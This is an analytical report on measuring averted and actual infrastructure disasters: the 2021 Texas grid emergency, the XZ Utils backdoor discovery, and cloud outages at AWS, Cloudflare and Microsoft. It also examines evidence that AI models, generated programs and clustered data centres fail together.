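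If people stop the same share of disasters at every size, the exceedance curve moves down but keeps its slope. But operators probably try hardest when the most is at stake, which would make the slope steeper. Suppose an outage that would have reached x times the threshold stops at x^0.6 times instead. An outage that would have reached 10 times the threshold then stops at about 4 times, and one that would have reached 100 times stops at about 16. If the true tail index α is 0.6, the recorded index is α/0.6, or 1.0, which is close to the value for the western North American grid. The table shows what would happen if people stopped intervening.

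| Size, in multiples of the threshold | Share of outages larger, with rescue | Share larger, without rescue | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 4 | 2.5 times |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 16 | 6 times |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 63 | 16 times |

Rescues would have to be routine to distort the slope this much. The fitted α depends on the average logarithm of outage sizes, so a few famous cases hardly change it. If one of the 123 blackouts in the North American tail would have reached three times its recorded size without intervention, using the larger size would lower α only from 1.16 to 1.15.

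To estimate the real effect, an analyst would need to know how many potential disasters there were, how large each would have become, and how the share that people stopped varied with size. Outage records rarely contain any of this. Even with good records, it would take about 90 years to confirm that a once-in-a-decade disaster had become twice as frequent.

### Texas, XZ Utils and Amazon

Early on 15 February 2021, power stations in Texas were failing faster than ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, could replace them. When demand exceeds supply, a grid's frequency falls below its normal level (60 hertz, or Hz, in the United States). At 1:51 a.m. the Texas grid's frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, and it stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed that low for nine minutes, many generators would have disconnected automatically. FERC and NERC estimate that the grid would then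 have lost about 17,000 MW more generation, which could have blacked out the whole grid.

Operators prevented this by cutting off customers. They ordered cuts of 1,000 MW at 1:20 a.m. and had raised the total to 10,500 MW by 2 a.m., when the frequency was returning to normal. The cuts peaked at 20,000 MW that evening. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during the freeze, and at least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected with the outages. The outages were themselves a disaster, but a total blackout would have been about three times as large as the peak cuts, because demand on the grid was about 61,600 MW when the frequency was lowest. FERC and NERC say that only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread if the frequency had fallen slightly further and triggered automatic cuts.

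The federal log makes the event look smaller still. The Department of Energy's *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021) has 15 separate entries for load shedding in Texas that month. The largest is 7,214 MW, and three have no megawatt figure. The log also has an entry, with a size of 0 MW, for a control centre in Travis County that lost the ability to monitor or control its equipment for more than two and a half hours on the afternoon of 15 February.

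Chance played a larger part in the discovery of a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program used in many Linux systems. In two versions, someone had hidden code that interfered with how servers check remote logins, probably to let an attacker in. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that login attempts on an affected machine took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

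Andres Freund found the backdoor in xz by accident while measuring the speed of other software. Freund noticed that failed logins were using too much computing power, then remembered an odd error in an automated test from a few weeks earlier. In *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024), Freund wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

By then the backdoor had mostly reached only pre-release versions of Linux, so there was no outage to record. The size of the averted disaster is also much harder to estimate than in Texas, where the whole grid is an upper limit, because it would have depended on how many servers installed the program and what the attacker wanted. Freund became suspicious because one slow step in the hidden code caused a delay. The attacker had already revised the code once to remove other errors, and a faster version might have escaped notice.

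Engineers also limited the Amazon outage of October 2025. After the company's automation emptied the directory entry for its database, the system could make no further automatic updates. AWS reported that staff found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the entry less than two hours later.

Then the system that manages Amazon's physical servers failed too. It had so many servers to reconnect that its attempts timed out before they finished, and each timed-out attempt added to the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines, which solved the problem in a little over an hour. Later they switched off an automatic safety feature that was taking healthy equipment out of service. The record includes the length of the outage, but nobody can say how much longer it would have lasted without the engineers.

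### Lost skill and false reassurance

These rescues depended on skilled people, and automation may make such people rarer. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest, including emergencies, to human operators. The operators then get little practice at the work they are most needed for. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

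Skill may take years to disappear after a plant is automated, because the first people to supervise it had often run it by hand. Bainbridge mentions a concern that such plants are "riding on their skills", which later operators will not have. If that is right, outage records from the early years of automation will overstate how well later operators can stop disasters.

Operators also need time to understand what is happening. Bainbridge notes that people who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. The Texas operators had less than five minutes to spare at the worst point, but they had been following the decline since before midnight. Someone who had left the grid to an AI system until the alarm sounded would have started with much less information. However, Bainbridge draws on studies of industrial plants and aircraft, and does not measure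 how many more disasters result from lost skill.

A successful rescue can make people less careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a space project that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than those who did not. Those who knew seemed to feel safer, though they did not necessarily believe that failure had become less likely. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite similar field data, in which people whose homes escaped a flood by luck let their flood insurance lapse.

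How people respond to a near miss also depends on how they see it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise. Most of the choices were about imagined situations, so the effect could be smaller in a real control room. If it does carry over, a company that has just avoided a collapse could decide it needs fewer operators.

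### Outages that people cause

Automation also prevents some human mistakes. In the earlier example, it lowered the share of potential disasters that people stop from 90% to 80%, which doubled the number of disasters. If it also kept half of all potential disasters from starting, the two effects would cancel out. If it prevented more than half, the grid would be safer.

It is hard to say how many outages people cause, because that depends on what counts as human error. Bainbridge pointed out that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble, and that people report some errors more readily than others and may disagree about where an error began. The flaw behind Amazon's outage was a human error in the sense that people designed the software, but more automation would not have removed it.

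The outages of November 2026, which affected an American bank, an airline and Microsoft's email service, are similarly hard to classify. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reported that most were attributed to software patching. Institutions were rushing to update their systems because AI models can find and exploit weaknesses quickly. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering, told Walker that organisations were "cutting out the cross checks" and other safeguards. If Woods is right, r is falling because of cost as well as speed. Liz Fong-Jones, of the software company Honeycomb, said that "no one notices when things go right" and doubted that AI was to blame.

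Automatic protection can also act faster than people. Grid operators usually cut demand by hand when the frequency falls slowly, but relays, which are automatic switches, do it when the frequency falls fast. In Texas, relays were set to start disconnecting customers at 59.3 Hz, beginning with 5% of demand. The frequency fell no lower than 59.304 Hz, but that was close enough for relays to disconnect about 276 MW. Bainbridge agrees that failures lasting only seconds need a reliable automatic response, and says that engineers who can't provide one should not build the system if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

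Human intervention can also do harm. When operators in Texas cut off customers, they also cut power to some of the gas facilities that supplied the power stations, which worsened the fuel shortage. FERC and NERC could not establish by how much. As the cuts grew, operators also had to cut off some of the circuits reserved for the relays, so the relays would have had less demand to disconnect in a sudden collapse.

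Even so, the relays alone did not fully protect Texas that night. Between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz, generators would disconnect after nine minutes, but automatic power cuts to ordinary customers had not begun, so operators had to make the cuts themselves. Now that engineers know about this gap, they could close it by changing a setting. Automation is likely to raise the share of disasters stopped when failures are fast and familiar, and to lower it when nobody has planned for them, as with Amazon's second problem.

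### How to measure what operators prevent

American electricity companies already have to report some near misses to the Department of Energy, including public appeals to save power and any complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre that lasts 30 minutes or more. They also describe the actions they took. The department could improve these reports by asking for an estimate of how large the blackout would have been without those actions. Including the estimate would also present the event as a disaster that almost happened, which made people more cautious in the experiments.

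Voluntary reports are less useful for measuring a trend. ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting*, a web page from one of the regional bodies that oversee the US grid, encourages companies to take part in a programme that analyses disturbances. If more companies join, the number of known near misses will rise even with no change in the grid.

Simulation could provide the missing comparison. Engineers could replay a real emergency such as the one in Texas with operators acting as they did, acting five minutes later, and not acting at all, while the automatic protection stays on. Repeating this for many emergencies would show what share of disasters people stop and whether they are better at stopping large ones. Engineers would also not have to wait many decades for real events. A cloud provider could run the same trial on a copy of its systems and add a version in which an AI model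 replaces the engineers.

However, as Bainbridge notes, nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so these trials would be most informative about failures that engineers already understand. Luck like Freund's is even harder to reproduce. To study hidden software flaws, a company could plant harmless faults in its own code and count how many its staff find, how many an AI reviewer finds, and how many both miss.

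## Whether cloud and AI outages are reaching further

Published figures do not clearly show that outages are getting bigger, partly because they measure different things. Many people concluded that outages were growing after a fault at Microsoft in November 2026 stopped email in more than 70 countries for almost a day and several other well-known systems failed within the same week. An outage's footprint, the amount of activity it stops, could be growing for two reasons. More organisations may depend on the same providers, in which case an analyst can correct the old record by scaling it up. Failures may also have started to spread in new ways, and scaling would not be enough to account for that.

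### How to measure a footprint

Duration is the simplest measure, but it depends on when an outage counts as over. Microsoft put its November outage at almost 24 hours. CyberCube, a company that models cyber losses for insurers, counted 18 hours of severe disruption and 38 hours in total. The Amazon outage of October 2025 lasted three hours, or more than fourteen if the count includes the services that relied on the failed database. Duration also doesn't show how many people lost a service.

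The most widely quoted outage figures come from Downdetector, a website where people report that an app or site isn't working. Gioino (2026), in *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, calls it the closest thing to a public scoreboard, since no US agency publishes a running count of outages. Downdetector's numbers are available within minutes, but they measure how many people notice a failure and report it. According to the Internet Society's *Too Big to Fail?*, a Facebook outage in March 2024 drew 11.1 million reports. The CrowdStrike failure that July drew fewer than five million, although it disrupted airlines and emergency services.

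People also blame the wrong service. During the Microsoft outage, reports of problems with Google's Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, thinks this was probably because emails to Outlook users bounced and the senders assumed their own service had failed.

Report totals also depend on how reports are counted. MobileSyrup (2025) gives over 17 million reports for the Amazon outage, while CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2025* gives over four million. The figures probably differ because, according to Malinga (2025) in *Biggest outages of 2025*, Downdetector's global totals add up the reports about every affected service, while its regional figures cover one service at a time.

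Another approach is to count the organisations that an outage stops. CRN found that the Amazon outage affected over 1,000 companies, and CyberCube estimated more than 70,000. For *The Definitive AWS Outage Report 2025*, IncidentHub searched the status pages of other software companies for incidents that they attributed to Amazon. A count made this way leaves out every company that has no status page or does not name its supplier.

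Providers' own reports are selective too. IncidentHub detected 38 outages at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in 2025, but AWS promises a public summary only for issues with "broad and significant customer impact". An analyst can work with a record that includes only events above a threshold, as blackout researchers do, but "significant" is not a numerical threshold, and its meaning could change from year to year.

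Insured losses are measured in money, which makes events easier to compare, but insurance covers only part of the harm. Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, reports that cover for a failure at an outside provider commonly starts after a waiting period of eight to 12 hours. Many policies cover failures that no attacker caused only if they specifically include them. With an eight-hour waiting period, insurers would pay nothing for a seven-hour outage that stops 10,000 companies but may receive claims for a nine-hour outage that stops 100.

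Estimates of total economic loss are even rougher. Haranas cites an estimate by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, that a high-impact outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour. At that rate, a 24-hour outage would cost one business about $44 million and 10,000 businesses about $440 billion. That total is hard to believe for the Microsoft outage, since CyberCube found that workarounds were widely available and that most of the reported harm was inconvenience and lost productivity.

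### AWS, Cloudflare and Microsoft compared

| | AWS, October 2025 | Cloudflare, November 2025 | Microsoft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two copies of a program updated the same directory entry | An oversized file for a bot-detection model | A bug from July, extra traffic and lost capacity |
| Spread | From a database to the services that relied on it | To machines across the whole network | From overloaded servers to healthy ones, across regions |
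| Duration | 14.5 hours | About 3 hours, nearly 6 to full recovery | Almost 24 hours |
| User reports | Over 17 million | Over 3.3 million | About 7.8 million |
| Insured loss (CyberCube) | $38 million to $581 million | – | Probably under $100 million, at most $350 million |

The Amazon outage began in the program that updates the database's directory entry. For safety, AWS runs three copies of this program, each in a different zone. On 19 October one copy was running late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left the entry empty. Most of the damage was in northern Virginia, and customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use them. But for about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region because the software looked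 up their user groups in Virginia.

Cloudflare's failure passed through an AI system, but the AI did not cause it. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed who could see certain database tables, and an automatic query then listed many of the bot-detection model's inputs twice. The model normally used about 60 inputs, and the software crashed when it received a file with more than its limit of 200. Within minutes, ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, saw errors at a significant percentage of the Cloudflare-dependent services it tracked. The failure was the first in more than six years to stop most of Cloudflare's core traffic. Cloudflare first reported that the main failure lasted about three hours, but later put it at about two.

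Some Cloudflare customers were still on an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave all their traffic a bot score of zero. Websites that block bots therefore turned away real visitors. A count of error messages would miss this harm. As more services act on the output of AI models, wrong answers may stop as much activity as crashes do, but an outage record would include only the crashes.

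Information Age obtained Microsoft's preliminary report, which describes a cascade of failures (*Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, 2026). In July, Microsoft had updated the gateway servers that carry traffic into its office services. The update contained a bug that appeared only under certain heavy loads. Tests missed it because they ran on older, weaker hardware that was less prone to the problem, and the bug caused no trouble for more than three months.

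About 15 hours before the main outage, Teams, Microsoft's messaging and meeting service, had a fault of its own. It switched to another gateway, as designed, but that gateway also carried email. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason, so each remaining server had about 16% more work than usual even before the Teams traffic arrived. As servers froze, traffic-management software sent their users to healthy ones, which then froze too. In under two hours more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, which would have left each of the rest with five times its normal load. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate problem stopped them from working.

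News reports disagree widely about how many people this outage affected. Haranas writes of hundreds of thousands of users "if not more". Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, writes that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. Kehoe reports that the platform has more than 450 million paid seats, a figure closer to a maximum than to a count of people who lost email. The 7.8 million reports equal less than 2% of those seats. If the share of users who complain rose from 2% to 4%, the outage would appear twice as large even if it affected the same number of people.

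The Microsoft outage lasted longest of the three. Worldwide, hourly user reports stayed at or above a fifth of their peak for about 20 hours, roughly twice as long as in any other large outage of the past year. Amazon's outage drew more than twice as many reports, but that total includes complaints about other companies' services that run on AWS, while Kehoe's figures for Microsoft cover only Microsoft's own services.

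CyberCube's estimates are more comparable, because the same company made both. It expected the Amazon loss to fall near the low end of its range, and Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) put the likely figure at about $40 million. The Microsoft and Amazon ranges overlap almost entirely, so they show no clear growth in losses. Other estimates of the Microsoft loss run from $300 million to $700 million. Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, reports a range of $100 million to $1 billion. Even $1 billion is well below the level at which investors in cyber catastrophe bonds, who take on insurers' most extreme losses, would have to pay.

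A longer comparison does not show a trend either. The largest outage on Downdetector drew 11.1 million reports in 2024 and over 17 million in 2025. In 2026, up to late November, the largest was Microsoft's. Three yearly maxima are far too few to reveal a change in a heavy-tailed quantity, and the 2024 outage was at a social network, not at a service that other businesses depend on.

### The cluster of November 2026

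The Microsoft outage was the first of several failures in six days. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists six of them, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, had another.

| Date | Organisation | Effect | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 Nov | Microsoft | Email and Teams down worldwide | A bug, extra traffic and lost capacity |
| 13 Nov | Workday (business software) | Over 10,000 companies affected | An unintended link between recovery systems and live databases |
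| 13 Nov | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | All US departures stopped for over four hours; about 12,500 cancellations | Overloaded routers and unstable older equipment |
| 16 Nov | United Airlines | Pilots could not get final aircraft weights; fewer than 150 flights affected | A technology problem |
| 16 Nov | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed payments, including some at other banks | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
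| 17 Nov | Apple | App Store, iCloud and Apple Pay disrupted | An internal update |
| 17 Nov | NSA | Internal classified network offline | A fault during routine maintenance |

US officials found no sign of a cyberattack. They thought the most likely cause was the rush to patch software flaws, thousands of which AI models had found in the preceding months. In October AI helped to uncover serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on patches that followed the PHP alert. Senator Mark Warner also saw "good reason to believe" that efforts to make systems safer had unintentionally caused the disruptions.

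The stated causes support this explanation less than the officials' remarks do. Only the NSA's outage has been specifically linked to security patching, and that was by Clayton. The agency itself mentioned only routine maintenance. Microsoft's bug dates from July, long before the PHP alert, and arrived in a fix for an earlier problem that the company did not immediately identify. At the FAA, the investigation pointed to two sites, and a contractor had been installing a new router at one of them. Apple and JPMorgan Chase did not say whether their faults had anything to do with security.

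The systems also had little in common. Some ran in the cloud, some in a company's own data centre and some on decades-old air traffic equipment. Mark Giles, the research director at Ookla, which owns Downdetector, told Gioino that the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Autumn 2025 had a similar run of outages. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, an accidental change to settings disrupted part of Microsoft's cloud nine days after the Amazon outage, and Cloudflare failed less than three weeks later.

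According to Walker, users in the United States filed nearly six million reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. By the end of the next day the seven-day total was 6.4 million, four times a typical week. One very large event at Microsoft accounts for about 3.9 million of those reports. Without it the total would have been about 2.5 million, compared with 1.6 million in an ordinary week.

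The number of outages was not unusual. Downdetector counts an outage as large if one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. Walker reports three major outages in the 30 days to 16 November, fewer than the typical five, while Gioino calls the 30-day count typical. Both can be right, because October was quiet and Apple's outage came a day after Walker's period ended.

This is evidence against a large effect from patching. If the rush had doubled the rate of major outages to ten every 30 days, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be only about 1%. A 50% increase is harder to rule out, because that chance would then be about 6%. These calculations do not cover smaller failures, which may have become more common. On 17 November, Downdetector flagged problems at 67 US services, the most on any day of the year, compared with the usual 16. However, the Gmail example suggests that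 some of those services were working normally.

Four large outages in one week is not very surprising either. Downdetector records slightly more than one a week on average. If they happened at random at that rate, four or more would fall in the same week once or twice a year. The past year had at least three such weeks, including the one at Christmas. That is slightly more than chance would usually produce, but busy seasons could explain it without any shared fault.

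Even if the failures had separate causes, the same pressure could have made all of them more likely. Walker notes that AI has sped up the writing of software, so the people who review it may miss more mistakes. That would cause a lasting rise in the rate of outages, but so far Downdetector's US and UK data show outages falling since about 2022, excluding the pandemic years. Outage rates per data centre have also fallen. Giles also described a cycle in which a bank launches something new, spends too little on resilience, suffers outages and then invests until they fall again. The outage rate at one bank can therefore rise for a few years without any lasting change in the process that produces outages.

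### Outages of AI services

Haranas's list of the biggest cloud outages of 2026 includes failures at AI companies, including several Claude outages in August. AI companies also depend on other providers. The Microsoft outage interrupted the company's own AI assistant, Copilot, and Haranas reports that it also affected OpenAI and Anthropic.

For a business that keeps a second AI model as a backup, how often the services fail together matters more than how often each one fails. Suppose that ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok were each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures were independent, all three would be down at once for about four seconds a year. An hour-long simultaneous failure would therefore be strong evidence of a link between them, such as a shared cloud provider or network.

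Users' complaints alone cannot establish that link. If one service fails, people may report others too, as they did with Gmail. Analysts should check the start and end times on each company's own status page, although these pages have gaps. Cloudflare hosted its status page elsewhere, but the page happened to go down during the company's November 2025 outage, and engineers mistook the coincidence for a sign of an attack.

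Services can also fail together without sharing any equipment. When one AI service stops, its customers may switch to another and overload it, much as redirected traffic overloaded Microsoft's servers. Automatic switching would speed this up. The status pages would then show failures minutes apart, whereas losing a shared supplier would usually stop all the services almost at once. An analyst could therefore use start times to begin separating cascades from common-mode failures, and end times to calculate how long each provider takes to recover.

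### More dependence or a new kind of failure

A cloud provider can become more reliable while its outages do more harm. Suppose a provider has a 10% chance each year of an outage that stops all of its customers, and 10,000 essential services depend on it. The expected footprint, meaning the average number of essential services stopped, is 1,000 a year. If the chance halves to 5% while the number of dependent services triples to 30,000, the expected footprint rises to 1,500. The maximum and the 99th percentile of the annual footprint both triple, from 10,000 services to 30,000.

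The process that causes outages has improved in this example, and an analyst who knows the customer numbers can still use the old record. Hines and colleagues did something similar when they adjusted old blackouts for growth in electricity demand. If every outage stops three times as many services, a power-law exceedance curve moves to the right but keeps its slope. With half as many outages, the frequency of those above any given large size changes by a factor of

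3^α / 2

The factor is 1.5 when the tail index α is 1 and 2.6 when it is 1.5.

Adjusting the outage record for customer numbers is not enough if the process that produces outages has changed. An outage might stop a larger share of a provider's customers than before, or several providers might begin to fail together. The Microsoft outage has some of these features, because it crossed barriers between regions and disabled email and messaging at the same time. An organisation that relied on Teams as its backup for email lost both. None of this required AI, and Microsoft has said that AI agents were not involved. Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb told Walker that such cascades are "a decades-old phenomenon".

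It is easier to argue that dependence on a few cloud companies is high than to show how fast it is growing. CRN reports that three providers hold nearly two-thirds of the cloud market. EU financial regulators and the UK Treasury have named Microsoft a critical supplier to their financial sectors. In *Outage Chaos*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mir (2026) argues that governments should use antitrust law and interoperability rules to reduce this dependence.

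However, an outage's footprint depends on how the provider divides its systems as well as on its market share. A provider with a fifth of the market might spread its customers evenly over 30 regions that fail separately, so that a typical fault stops less than 1% of cloud computing. But if it sends the same settings to all 30 regions at once, a single error in those settings can stop a fifth of cloud computing.

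To distinguish growing dependence from a change in the process that produces outages, providers would have to publish the duration of every outage above a fixed share of customers, and the share it stopped. Suppose an outage stops 20% of a provider's 10,000 customers for five hours, a loss of 10,000 customer-hours. Two years later the provider has 30,000 customers, and another five-hour outage stops 20% of them. The loss has tripled to 30,000 customer-hours, but it is still one hour per customer, so only dependence has grown. If the later outage had stopped 60% of customers, the loss per customer would also have tripled, and many such outages would indicate a change in the process.

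Regulators would also need a yearly count of the essential services that rely on each provider, directly or through another supplier. They would need a common label for incidents with the same cause, so that one shared fault does not count as many outages.

Large outages are frequent enough for such data to be useful soon. Downdetector records about 120 in two years, enough to detect a fall in the tail index from 1 to 0.8. Until then, Downdetector's counts of user reports could serve as a rough substitute, but only if the share of affected people who report an outage stays the same. Providers could check this by comparing those counts with their own records of failed requests.

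## Whether shared models, clustered data centres and automated decisions fail together

Past outages are a poor guide if systems that used to fail separately start to fail together. AI could cause this through shared models, clustered data centres and automated decisions. Data centres have already disconnected from the American grid together several times. The evidence that AI models fail together comes almost entirely from tests. Automated decisions were causing sudden failures long before modern AI.

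### Programs that share bugs

Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

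Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs eight programs failed at once, which would almost never happen if their faults were independent. When the researchers asked the students which parts had been hardest, most gave similar answers. People who never discuss a problem can apparently make the same mistake because they find the same part difficult.

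*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Five coding tools running 23 different models wrote the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 versions passed the first 200 tests. On the next million inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the shared bugs came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and they appeared across different tools and languages.

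Majority voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, while a group of three failed on 131. If the faults had been independent, a group would have failed less than once on average. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs each, slightly more than a single program, presumably because two of the three members had the same bug. An operator would find it hard to tell which kind of group it had, since a group with a shared bug would pass 200 new random tests about 92% of the time.

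*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement in reliability expected if the programs had failed independently. With five programs the figure was 44%, so the extra two barely brought the result closer to independence, much as the beta-factor calculation would suggest. The figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model, so mixing models helps but does not make failures independent.

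### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

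In the first set, the errors of models from the same company matched only about two percentage points more often than those of other models of similar accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, and the more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining errors matched.

Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a fair comparison has to subtract this agreement. A standard formula is

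k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, more than five times as many as under independence.

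Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this formula so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement and each model's confidence affects the result. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, comparing each model only with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, upgrading both a main model and its backup could make each more accurate but their mistakes less independent.

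The choice of backup can matter a great deal. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models had to judge which of two answers was better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between different versions of Google's Gemini. Between a leading model and an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the correlation was only 0.07. If two models are each wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

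p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models each err on 5% of cases, both err on the same case 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, 0.6% if the correlation between their errors is 0.07, and 2.2% if it is 0.42. With its lower correlation, an open-weight backup would give more protection than a second leading model, provided it was accurate enough for the job.

Some shared errors come from the questions, since models with little else in common may all choose the same tempting wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for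 tempting answers by setting a separate chance baseline for each question, based on what other models chose. This is a better way to test whether two models are unusually alike, but it matters little to an operator why a backup made the same error.

Other measures overstate the risk of shared failure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But if all three models give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, their errors are identical even if 70% was a reasonable forecast. Human forecasters' errors may be less correlated partly because their guesses are noisier.

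### From test answers to outages

None of these tests measured service failures. For a shared mistake to stop several services at once, the services would have to receive similar inputs at about the same time, act on the wrong answers, and have no other check that caught the errors. Two hospitals that use the same model for different patients will usually run into its weaknesses on different days. Companies also give the same model different instructions, documents and permissions. Test designers choose questions that many models get wrong, so the results are a poor guide to how often models make mistakes in routine work.

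Benchmarks can also understate the risk of simultaneous failure. They compare different models, so they don't capture the effect of a faulty update to one model that many companies share. They also don't cover outages that stop several chatbots at once.

Companies can have reason to choose the same model even when variety would be better for everyone. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Suppose an algorithm ranks applicants more accurately than either firm's own recruiters. Each firm may then do better by using it, whatever the other does, yet the two together can end up with worse employees than if neither had used it, even without an accident or faulty update. When both use the same ranking, the firm that chooses second often has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own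 recruiters would have given it an independent opinion.

Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with real CVs and 20 firms. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even when each firm picked its model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. This comparison overstates the harm from the models, because good human recruiters would also reject many of the same weak applicants.

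The harm may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proved a limit on the loss in one type of hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. All three studies are about hiring, so for infrastructure they mainly help explain why companies might not diversify on their own.

### Data centres that left the grid together

The evidence on clustered data centres comes from real events. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes one that began at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, when a lightning-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt power line in Virginia and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment at both ends of the line repeatedly switched it back on in case the fault had cleared. It had not, so the area had six short circuits in 82 seconds. The grid's protection worked correctly every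 time. Each short circuit lasted less than a tenth of a second and cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

When the voltage drops, a data centre switches to batteries or a flywheel. Many sites return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but some also count the dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, they stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres. The drop in demand raised the grid's frequency slightly and pushed its voltage to 7% above normal. Neither was dangerous, but operators had to bring the voltage down.

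In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, explains that companies copied designs from site to site and that "correlated design produced correlated tripping". This was a common-mode failure in which every part worked as designed. The computers kept running, so a record of cloud outages would not include it.

Older grid records hold few events like this because data centres used to be too small to affect the grid noticeably. Planners prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, and NERC notes that the grid had not historically lost this much demand at once after a fault. The Texas grid operator's count of such events has risen since 2023. NERC also mentions similar incidents at cryptocurrency mines and oil and gas sites, so these events can happen without AI. NERC (2026) has published a separate review of the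 mines.

The events have become larger. According to PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, about 1,500 MW dropped off the grid in the same part of Virginia on 17 February 2025. Utility Dive reports a NERC figure of 1,800 MW for what appears to be the same event, and a loss of 428 MW in another event that month. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that NERC counted two losses above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more above 100 MW.

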